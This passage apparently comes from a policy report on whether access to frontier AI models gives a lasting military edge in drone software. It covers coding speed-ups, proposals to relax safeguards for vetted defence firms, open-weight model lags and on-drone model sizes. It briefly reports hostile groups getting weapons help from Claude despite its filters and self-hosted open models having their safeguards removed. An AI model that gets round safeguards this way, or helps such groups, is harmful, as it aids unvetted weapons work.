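This is close to the factor of 16 to 20 calculated from Burke's hours for his drone control station, and the same doubts apply. Lavelle estimated the old time from memory, knew exactly what to ask for, and was writing something new and self-contained. He published his account two weeks after the request, too soon to report how well the tool worked in the squadron. By his description, most of the work usually came later, in a couple of months of revisions with the sailors who used the program.

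Some of the time Lavelle saved went into checking. He would have written five complete test cases for his own code, but wanted thirty before he trusted the AI's calculations. He warned that people without experience of these tools can end up working more slowly because they spend so long fixing bugs. He also thought that the models of the time probably introduced more security holes than an average programmer, and expected security approval to become the main bottleneck once units started producing hundreds of such programs. A program for a drone's terminal guidance would need many more than thirty tests, because a bug in it could kill someone, while a bug in a flight-planning tool would mostly waste time.

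Lavelle's program did not involve autonomy, and he advised colleagues to begin with software that is not critical to safety. His article mentions autonomous drones only in a prediction that future models would probably write in days the drone software that now takes years and millions of dollars. He also expected small uncrewed aircraft to benefit sooner than crewed ones because they are easier to get approved. That fits the evidence from Ukraine, where companies can send software updates to drones that units already have.

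A more recent comparison shows that the gains depend heavily on how people access the models. In September 2026 an unnamed American official told Vincent that they could do as much work in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the set-up of GenAI.mil, which could not read email and did not let the official build agents or connect other programs to the models. These restrictions may vary between offices, since a GenAI.mil team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents in July.

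The official did office work, and the figure is one person's impression, but it still casts some doubt on the idea of privileged access. A government that has contracts with several leading AI companies gave this employee a worse tool than anyone can buy. Defence companies are not tied to the portal, and their engineers can use commercial coding agents on any project that isn't secret. The people best placed to gain are therefore outside the government, and are also the least likely to publish their development times.

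Most people who speak publicly about the gains have something to sell or defend. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the talks over restrictions, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. The Pentagon, announcing the additions to GenAI.mil, said that it would "deploy capabilities faster than our adversaries can adapt". Neither provided a measurement. The ten start-ups that dropped Claude are better evidence, though only of use. They set about replacing it, so they evidently found an AI assistant worth having for defence work, but that doesn't show how much time it saved them or whether any of them used it for autonomy. No American company or military unit appears to have published a measured comparison for autonomy software.

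### Trusted access for drone developers

GovAI found that safeguards and private weights are both obstacles for developers of military drones, but the two affect different people. An engineer who needs code for a tracking program doesn't need the weights, because the finished program runs without the model, so only the safeguards are a problem.

A team that wants to run a general-purpose model on board the aircraft needs the weights, or at least a small version made for the purpose. Relaxing the model's filters will not provide either. GovAI suggests that AI companies consider building such versions for the military, though they have so far treated doing so as a low priority.

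To address the safeguards, GovAI proposes trusted access, in which an AI company would check a defence firm's identity and business, then give its engineers a coding tool with fewer restrictions than the public version. Claude Gov already worked on a similar principle for government customers. Ordinary accounts can be a poor fit. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. A drone company with an ordinary account could face similar refusals whenever a request mentions a target.

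It is uncertain how much such refusals delay work. The Russian and Yemeni groups that Anthropic caught got considerable help despite the filters. A legitimate American firm has no need to hide what it is doing, so it might be refused more often than a group that disguises its requests. GovAI also bases its case on the alternatives, which are less reliable American models or Chinese models that could contain vulnerabilities.

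GovAI accepts that there are valid safety concerns about speeding up autonomous weapons, and asks only that AI companies weigh them against the risks of staying out. One concern is that the software is not ready, a point Amodei made about Claude itself. The drone that hit an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia shows what can happen when an army uses autonomous software that cannot reliably avoid walls, and faster coding would not have made anyone test that drone more carefully.

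In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered deep staff cuts at its testing office. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it then took on seven more AI suppliers for its secret networks without adding evaluators, staff or lawyers to match. If trusted access doubled the amount of autonomy code reaching the evaluators, they would have to take longer or check less. Steckler, who is also a research scholar at GovAI, warns that careless use of autonomous systems for lethal decisions could endanger soldiers and make it easier to start a conflict. The former officials who backed Anthropic in court object that the Pentagon has not explained how lethal autonomous weapons fit its commitment to obey international law.

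Giving defence firms accounts with relaxed safeguards also creates a security risk. Russian hackers have broken into companies that make drone components, and if those companies had held such accounts, the hackers might have been able to use them too. An AI company can reduce this risk by monitoring accounts for unusual activity, but a defence firm doing secret work may not want its use monitored.

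The objections are strongest for software that chooses targets and much weaker for navigation without GPS or obstacle avoidance, where better code could make a drone safer for bystanders. An AI company could therefore start by letting vetted firms use its models for those safer functions, and withhold target selection until the Pentagon has rebuilt its capacity for testing. The boundary would be hard to enforce, because a program that tracks a runner for a rescue team can also track a soldier. But the company would at least know who the firms were and could revoke their access.

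The legal dispute limits the options for now. While the supply-chain label stands, Anthropic can hardly offer trusted access to companies whose lawyers are telling them to consider dropping its products. OpenAI, Google and xAI don't face this barrier.

### The first Drone Dominance competition

A Ukrainian producer working with a British partner won the first phase of Drone Dominance, the Pentagon's programme for buying cheap attack drones in large numbers. The result suggests that access to frontier models had not yet given American drone makers a large advantage, since such an advantage ought to have shown in a contest with foreign companies on American terms.

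The result is a poor measure of software, because a contest between finished drones also tests their airframes, motors and radio links, and a good pilot can make up for weak autonomy software. It also does not separate competitors with AI from those without it, because Ukrainian and British engineers can buy the same commercial coding assistants as Americans. It does show that any extra access American companies had did not outweigh the winner's other strengths, most obviously Ukraine's experience of building cheap drones in quantity for soldiers who report every fault.

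Expensive American systems struggled in Ukraine at first, and Ukrainian soldiers openly criticized them. Steckler writes that some firms succeeded by developing and testing on the battlefield and designing for mass production, and the American companies that have done well in the war seem to have followed this path. Drones from Eric Schmidt's companies have now flown thousands of missions in Ukraine. An American firm with a frontier coding agent still has to send people there to find out what its software gets wrong, although the agent may let them fix the errors before the next flight.

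## How far behind states without access to the best models are

The best model that anyone can download is Chinese. The newest estimate, from December 2026, is that it performs about as well as the best publicly available American model did three months earlier. Other estimates from this year range from four to eight months, partly because they cover different models and use less familiar tests. All these estimates are based on general skills such as mathematics and coding, so they are only a rough guide to how much a better model would help with drone software.

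### How researchers count the months

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models of different ages on one scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score, then counted the days since.

On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led all models with 368.

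This gap grows by a day every day between open-weight releases. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Other major open-weight models were 71 to 175 days behind at release.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities and computing power, combines many benchmarks into its own index. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used that index and found that open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May, up from three months in a study the previous October. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

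It is uncertain how far any one model lags. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the plausible range for Kimi's score was 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi. Some of this error probably affects all models alike, so the gap between models may be more certain than their individual scores.

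The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, has reported larger gaps. It assumes that a model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)) chance of completing a benchmark task with difficulty δ. To measure how far behind a model is, CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the benchmark results, then checks when American models first reached the same ability. In May, CAISI (2026) used this method to estimate that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models.

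On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of completing a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good. If DeepSeek completes a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should complete it about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any scores, and some were private, so a company could not have prepared its model for those. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs American chip controls, so it has a stake in the result, but its method seems sounder than letting a developer choose its own benchmarks. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

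Some reports that month described a much smaller gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 in a ranking by Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. But preferences between short answers are weak evidence of how well a model handles long engineering tasks. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when British and American government institutes tested it on offensive cyber tasks.

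Percentages can also make the gap look small. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart. On Epoch's index, a lag of four months came to 8 points, about 5 percent of the top score.

The faster the leading models improve, the further behind a lag of a few months leaves a developer. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. But it rose from 159 in April 2026 to 174 in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 set a record that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend. If that pace continues, a three-month lag will put a developer more points behind than it did in 2025.

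### Whether the gap is smaller for coding

Coding matters most for drone developers, and the size of the coding gap depends on the test. The table gives some of CAISI's July results, in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
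| Fixing faults in well-known public code | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (test not public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on browser software | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

These models all score close to the maximum on the mathematics and science tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish between them. On the two coding tests, GLM-5.2 came within six points of GPT-5.5 at fixing faults in public code, but scored only about half as much as GPT-5.5 on the secret test, PortBench. The public problems, or similar ones, may have been in the models' training data, and PortBench may also be harder.

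PortBench tests whether a model can reproduce a working command-line program in a different programming language. This resembles adapting existing autopilot code to a new flight computer, although PortBench doesn't test code in flight. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Open-weight models have improved since then. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had earned Anthropic most of its revenue. There could still be a large gap on difficult work. In Anthropic's simulated drone tests, Kimi K3 came fairly close to Claude Opus 5 at releasing a payload over a fixed target, but its software almost never hit a vehicle moving at road speed.

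Researchers have measured the gap in cyber skills more often. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's later estimate for Epoch, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is near the top of that range. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi had matched a model from June on three new simulated networks.

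AI models' hacking skills affect drone development indirectly, through theft. Russian hackers used Claude when they stole a drone vision company's development kit. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the open-weight GLM 5.3 has since built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. A group with such a model would not need a Claude account, which Anthropic could close.

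### Restricted and unreleased models

Raschka's estimate leaves out models that the public cannot use, and he notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic limits its Mythos models to approved organisations. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 at building browser attacks, but only two points ahead on PortBench. Counting Mythos Preview therefore widens the gap a lot for browser attacks but hardly at all for the skill PortBench tests, which is closer to drone programming.

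A developer can restrict access to a model without withholding its engineering ability from everyone else. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic explained that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A drone company with access to Mythos would benefit mainly from fewer refusals, if Anthropic allowed it to use the model for weapons work at all.

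Outsiders cannot measure how far ahead unreleased models are. If a company uses a model internally for two months before selling it, a foreign developer three months behind the public version is five months behind the company's own staff. But those staff mostly build AI, not drones, so the extra two months become a military advantage only if the company gives drone developers early access. There is little public sign that any company has done so.

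### China

China is the only American rival with models close to the frontier, so its military developers can keep working no matter what American companies decide about access. Even so, some weapons developers there have used Claude.

Public records link DeepSeek's models to military drones. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records for *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025). It found that a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Beihang University, known for military aviation research, had applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions when targeting small, slow, low-flying aircraft.

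Patents and tenders are evidence of what the Chinese military wants, but Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed. These documents probably also leave out the use of AI that could speed up development most, because an engineer can download a model to help with a tracking program without a tender or a patent. China could therefore be using AI assistants widely in drone work with almost no public trace.

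### Russia and Iran

Neither Russia nor Iran makes a general-purpose model that rivals the best Chinese ones, but both can use open-weight models. By Raschka's measure, that puts them about three months behind the public frontier, plus however long they take to get a new model running.

A small team needs only modest hardware to run Kimi. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. If the model is compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory. It would fit on two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each, which together have about 2.3 terabytes. A sanctioned state could plausibly smuggle in two servers, though it would need many more to give thousands of engineers several AI agents each.

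Open-weight models also have an advantage for weapons work. CAISI warns that anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. An engineer whose requests mention targets may find a model that is three months behind but never refuses more useful than a better one that often refuses.

Some users in these countries get the newest models anyway. The Russian freelancers who were developing a drone swarm used Claude Code, and OpenAI has described an Iranian propaganda campaign that used its models. Such users have no lag until the company providing the model notices them. There is much less public evidence of Iranian drone developers using these models than of Russian ones.

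### American allies

Companies in allied countries can usually buy the same public models as American companies, on the same day. But their supply depends on decisions by the US government and a few American companies. President Trump's order against Anthropic applied to federal agencies, but he issued it within days of the dispute becoming an ultimatum. A foreign government would have less influence over a similar order on exports.

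Raschka's figures suggest that an ally that lost access to the best models would fall back about three months if it switched to Kimi K3.1 Pro, or about six if it ruled out Chinese models and switched to Ergo. The setback could be larger at first, because engineers would have to set up the new model and learn its weaknesses.

Britain has somewhat better access than most states because its AI Security Institute safety-tests restricted models such as Mythos 5, but this does not give British drone makers the right to use them.

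### Chips, rented computers and distillation

China looks much further behind in computing power than in model scores. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei's chips to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls limit both the quality and the number of chips Huawei can make.

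Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is among the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite pictures and public documents to estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. Although Horinger can supply its AI chips with up to 286 megawatts, China's plentiful electricity does not make up for less efficient chips.

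Chinese companies have narrowed the gap by renting foreign computers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, put this capacity at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A new American rule may prevent that growth. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that since 19 November advanced chips have needed a licence if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

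EconoTimes reported that the limits could delay Z.ai's next model from November into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year or more. Slower releases could leave everyone who relies on open weights further behind. If each new model comes out two months behind the frontier and no other company fills the gap, a release every six months means the lag grows from two months to eight before the next model arrives, and averages five. With a release every year, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight.

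Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is the other main way to catch up, because it takes fewer resources than discovering the same abilities independently. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the Chinese progress that comes from domestic computing power, talent and data from the progress that comes from the United States. The second group includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. They give distillation special attention because it may contribute a lot and American companies could act against it.

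Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much distillation contributes. The Decoder suggests it as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. That would make sense if American filters blocked the most useful answers, since a model cannot learn from answers it never receives. Filters on weapons work could leave distilled models similarly weak at guidance software. Account bans are difficult to enforce, though, as Anthropic found when Alibaba switched to a second set of accounts.

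In *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) says that November's moves against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation came at the same time, and gives an illustration in which the US lead grows from three to six months up to nine months. This is a commentator's projection, and the effect will take time to appear. The measures cannot take back model weights that people have already downloaded. Training a drone's detector takes far less computing power than training a frontier model, so China has enough chips for that work even if its next general-purpose model is late.

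### Which model fits on a drone

The comparison so far covers models that engineers use in an office. A model on the aircraft has to run on the drone's chip and battery, and the largest models are far too large to do so.

One of Nvidia's bigger Jetson modules, the AGX Orin, has 64 gigabytes of memory and uses up to 60 watts. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 22 times as much memory, and even if it fitted, it would be slow. Kimi uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. Those parameters take up 52 gigabytes at half a byte each, and the chip would have to read them all for every token. It can read about 205 gigabytes a second, so Kimi would produce at most four tokens a second and take about a minute to write 200 words. A model with two billion parameters could produce around 200 tokens a second but handle far fewer situations.

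A bigger chip eases both limits but is heavier, costs more and drains the battery faster. Keeping the model in a data centre avoids the weight, but then the drone needs a radio link that an enemy can jam. GovAI therefore expects militaries to put their most sophisticated autonomy first on computers outside the drone and on small numbers of large, expensive aircraft. It expects cheap, mass-produced drones to carry simpler models.

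GovAI forecasts that today's frontier capability will take at least one to three years to fit on most drones, assuming current hardware limits and efficiency gains continue. To fit the Jetson in that time, the model in the example above would have to halve in size every three to eight months, between four and five times in total, without losing ability.

Epoch's scores suggest that the lower end of the forecast is possible, at least for larger drones. In February 2026 a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion parameters scored 144.9, about the level the best closed models had reached in spring 2025. When compressed, it would take up less than 20 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a large Jetson. It was then about eleven months behind the frontier on general tests. Most small drones carry weaker chips, and GovAI stresses that its forecast covers only what a drone could physically carry.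 The model would still have to run fast enough and fly the drone well.

Epoch's scores for smaller models also lend some support to GovAI's warning that American forces may have to choose between Chinese open-weight models and inferior American ones. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has more than three times as many parameters as that version of Qwen but scored 140.8. However, it was six months older, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Google's small Gemma 4 also did better than many larger models at flying simulated missions in MissionBench, so the best model on a general index may not be the best one for a drone.

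If American companies shrank their frontier models for military use, privileged access would affect the software on the drone as well as the tools engineers use to develop it. However, a rival might copy the model from a captured drone.

### EdgeRunner 20B's claim to match GPT-5

EdgeRunner AI, an American company, further trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) report that the resulting model matches or beats GPT-5 on most of their military tests. At half a byte per parameter, a model of this size needs about 10 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good laptop.

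They compared the two models on four sets of questions, with each model set to low, medium or high reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Combat arms (180 questions) | Combat medicine (446) | Cyber operations (142) | General military knowledge (5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tie | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 better |
| Medium | Tie | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner better |
| High | EdgeRunner better | GPT-5 better | Tie | EdgeRunner better |

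EdgeRunner won three comparisons, lost two and tied seven. A tie means only that the difference was not statistically significant, which can easily happen when a test has few questions. On cyber operations at medium effort, EdgeRunner made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5, but the standard error was 56 points, so the test could have missed a large difference in either direction.

The five clear results are also less secure than they look, because twelve comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold would often produce a winner by chance. After a standard correction for this, one win for EdgeRunner and two for GPT-5 remain significant.

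The claim is strongest for general military knowledge, where the test had 5,000 questions, enough for a precise result. EdgeRunner's error rate on them was within about 6 percent of GPT-5's at every setting. But FitzGerald and colleagues wrote the questions using a variant of the process that produced their training data, though they changed the instructions and removed close overlaps. Army officers checked the questions, and another AI model marked the answers. The company keeps the questions and the absolute scores secret, though American military staff and civil servants can ask to audit them.

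All four tests consist of written questions and answers, many based on official manuals. A model that can give the correct procedure for treating a wound may be useful to a medic without a network connection. But the tests did not involve camera images, flight or programming, so they provide no evidence that EdgeRunner 20B could replace a frontier model in developing or controlling a drone. GPT-5 was also well behind the frontier by late 2026. It scored 150 on Epoch's index, and Fable 5.2 scored 174.

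Park and colleagues' drone tests are better evidence that task-specific training can make up for a model's small size. Their two-billion-parameter model, trained to follow a moving object, did so with a real drone more often than either frontier model. A state with good flight data and a small open-weight model could repeat that kind of training without access to any frontier model.

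## Whether a lead in models becomes a lasting military lead

Drone developers without the best American models are roughly three to eight months behind, depending on the estimate. That gap matters militarily only if engineers with the better model get much more done during it, if their armed forces then use the results, and if rivals can't quickly copy or counter them. Political scientists were debating the last two conditions long before AI could write much software, while the first can be roughly assessed with simple arithmetic.

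### An illustrative model of the lead

Suppose two states start with equally good drone software. One gets a new AI model L months before the other and completes its drone projects m times as fast while it alone has the model. The speed-up m applies to the whole schedule, including tests and approval, not just coding.

If one state has a model L months before its rival and works m times as fast with it, in those L months it does work that would take the rival mL months. The rival does L months of work in that time, so it falls (m − 1)L months of work behind. Once the rival has the same model, it also works m times as fast and can do the missing work in (m − 1)L/m months, which is the leader's remaining lead in calendar time.

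The table uses speed-ups of 2.8, the highest from the invented schedules in the second chapter, and 1.25, which is nearer the low end. For L, it uses a short and a long estimate from the last chapter.

| Speed-up of the whole schedule (m) | Months of exclusive use (L) | Extra work, in months at the old pace | Lead on the calendar, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 1.25 | 8 | 2 | 1.6 |
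| 2.8 | 3 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 | 8 | 14.4 | 5.1 |

The last column equals L(1 − 1/m), which is always less than L. Even an AI model that made drone development infinitely fast would put its owner no more than eight months ahead of a rival that got the same model eight months later. If models keep improving and the rival gets each one eight months late, the lead approaches eight months but never exceeds it.

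These figures probably overstate the lead, because the rival has AI too. In the second chapter's fast-approval schedule, an assistant that made coding four times as fast cut the total from 14 weeks to five. If the rival's open-weight model makes coding three times as fast, its total falls to six weeks. The leader is only 1.2 times as fast as the rival, and eight months of exclusive use give it a calendar lead of about 1.3 months.

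The model also assumes that finished work keeps its value. An autopilot may stay useful for years, but a detector can go out of date within weeks if the enemy changes its camouflage. Suppose software is useless after three months. At m = 2.8, the leader always has 8.4 months' worth of current work against the rival's three, a large advantage while it lasts. But three months after the rival gets the same AI model, both sides' older work has expired and the lead is gone. A short lead could still matter a great deal if it coincided with an offensive.

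### How long an armed force takes to use new software

The analysis so far ends when the software is finished. Suppose the leading state needs 24 months to get from a new AI model to drones in regular use, and its rival needs six. If the rival gets the model in month eight, it fields its drones in month 14, ten months before the leader. To field its drones first, the leader would have to do so in less than 14 months, or less than nine if its exclusive use of the model lasted three months instead of eight.

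Both fielding times are invented. For comparison, the United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and Ukraine's best pilots soon began training. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and Steckler reports that several more months passed, with crashes linked to pilot error, before Ukraine could fly them consistently. This took so long even though the F-16 was a finished aircraft that many countries had flown for decades, and Ukraine was fighting for its survival.

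Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, developed adoption-capacity theory to explain such delays. According to his 2010 book, as quoted in a Strategic Studies Quarterly review, two factors mostly govern how a military innovation spreads. One is financial intensity, roughly how much the innovation costs and whether the necessary technology is sold commercially. The other is organisational capital, an armed force's ability to change its structure and habits.

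Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the aircraft carrier as an example of a technology whose inventor lost its lead. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918 but was the world's best at using battleships, so it saw aircraft mainly as a way to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields.

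He then applies the theory to AI and describes two possible outcomes. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, it will spread quickly and first movers will gain little. If the most important uses have no civilian counterpart, as may be true of software that coordinates a whole battle, they will be harder to copy and first movers will gain more. Training an AI system takes expensive computers, but a trained system is ordinary software and needs far less computing power to run.

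For drone software, this implies that cost will hold back few states. A guidance module costs at most a few hundred dollars, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies are developing AI software that works on several types of drone. How much the organisation must change depends on the use. Horowitz thought Maven would be fairly easy to adopt because analysing drone video faster threatened nobody's career. A terminal guidance module is similar, since the same soldier still flies the drone. But replacing crewed aircraft with large groups of cheap drones would threaten the careers of the pilots who run many air forces.

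The US Army's experience supports him. In Iraq in 2006, one of its task forces paired drones with Apache helicopters, and a commander told Steckler that the share of successful missions rose from 80 percent to as much as 95. But the Army continued to treat drones as support for helicopter crews. In 2016 the general in charge of its aviation centre argued against buying many more because they would start "taking away from manned platforms". Army drone operators are still enlisted soldiers and are paid less than helicopter pilots.

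Ukraine's commanders also resisted change because they at first thought first-person-view drones, and later fibre-optic ones, were too crude. Steckler writes that demand from the front overcame their doubts after Russia had gained an early advantage. This shows that fielding times can change quickly. If a major war cut the leader's time in the example from 24 months to 12, the leader would field its drones two months before the rival. Whether adoption cancels an American lead in AI therefore depends on whether the United States keeps its peacetime habits.

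A more general problem with the theory is that organisational capital is hard to measure in advance. Horowitz acknowledges that explanations based on military culture can become circular, because it may be unclear whether an armed force can adopt something until it has tried. The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who have often disagreed with him, object in H-Diplo/ISSF to his use of a terrorist group's age to measure its flexibility and think its size would be a better measure.

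The theory has had some success in predicting how drones spread. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, Kreuzer reviewed predictions he had made with it in 2014. As he had expected, few states had acquired large strategic drones, while small tactical ones had spread widely. This was his own assessment, but the pattern also fits what has happened in Ukraine.

### Why a few good applications may not be enough

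Horowitz compares AI to electricity. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, make the same comparison but draw almost the opposite conclusion. They define a general-purpose technology as one that can keep improving, finds many varied uses, and needs changes in other technologies before it produces large benefits. Factories, for instance, gained little from simply replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when engineers redesigned factories to give each machine its own motor. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but the full effect on manufacturing came in the 1920s.

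Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to affect armed forces slowly, through many modest improvements and through higher output in civilian industry. Most of its development takes place in the civilian economy, so they predict that the advantage will go to states with many companies and engineers that know how to use it. They call this the industrial dependency hypothesis.

Their main test case is how Britain and Russia used electricity up to the First World War. Russia was good at some applications. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and Japan sent officers to study at its mine school. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and it could not make important components when the war cut off imports. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. German forces could read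 much of the Russian radio traffic, and they took 100,000 prisoners.

Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the whole difference. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few non-military uses. Russia kept much closer to Britain in submarines, despite its weak shipyards. The comparison is sensible, but it covers only one technology and two countries.

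Modern Russia's drones fit the pattern well. The Molniya is an effective drone built around a foreign computer, much as the old mines were the work of a small group of specialists. One difference is that the foreign supply has continued despite sanctions.

The disagreement with Horowitz is partly about what counts as adopting AI. Ding and Dafoe don't count an army that has bought one dynamo as electrified, and presumably would not count one that has bought a guidance module as an AI-enabled force. If the advantage comes from the module itself, Horowitz's first outcome is more likely, because modules spread fast. If it comes from using AI throughout supply, intelligence, maintenance and manufacturing, a state with many skilled people could build a lead that lasts for decades, though more because of its engineers than because it had a better model for a few months.

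China could benefit as well as the United States, since it also has a large AI industry. According to Asia Policy (2025), Ding's later work explains shifts in power between states by how quickly each puts a new technology to use across its economy, rather than by who invents it. Ding thinks China is considerably worse at this than most accounts assume, according to Lawfare.

The timing in *Engines of Power* looks less secure. It suggests that AI's largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s if AI follows electricity's timetable. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge some evidence that such delays have been getting shorter. AI might shorten its own delay further because, unlike electricity, it can help adapt itself to each new use by writing much of the software. Human obstacles may last longer. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully,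 partly because captains saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

### What a rival can and cannot copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli argue that imitating weapons has become much harder than most scholars assume. They point out that Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, but a century later China was struggling to match American fighter jets. They conclude that weapons have become so complex that copying one no longer saves much time or money.

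Complex weapons are hard to copy, partly because small faults can ruin them. Gilli and Gilli's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) explains that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that engineers learn it by practice and never write it down. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Even if a spy copies the plans, they expect the thief's engineers to face long and expensive trial and error (*Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?*, 2019).

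*From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a reply to the Gillis in The Diplomat, objects that governments would not need export controls if complexity alone kept rivals from catching up. It adds that the Gillis say little about the arms trade, through which states sell each other advanced technology.

Cheap drones have little of this protection. An engine that fails once in a thousand flights would be excellent on a drone that flies once, and a copy that works four times in five may be good enough. SpektreWorks had its copy of the Shahed in combat within a year. A captured drone can also contain the software, and the Russian computers recovered after the Zaporizhzhia strike were not encrypted.

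An army that copies software from a downed drone gets the version that was on it when it fell. If one army updates its software every four weeks and the other needs six weeks to capture a drone, extract the program and adapt it, the copier will always be at least one version behind. The copier also gets the finished detector without the images used to train it or the staff who decide what to change next. The Gillis' argument therefore applies better to the organisation that keeps drone software current than to any one version of the software.

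AI assistants may make such know-how easier to get. Claude gave practical advice as well as code in Project Fetch and to the rocket cell in Yemen. Imitators have traditionally lacked such help. If open-weight models can provide it, progress in AI will help followers as well as leaders. Nobody has tested whether it helps one group more than the other.

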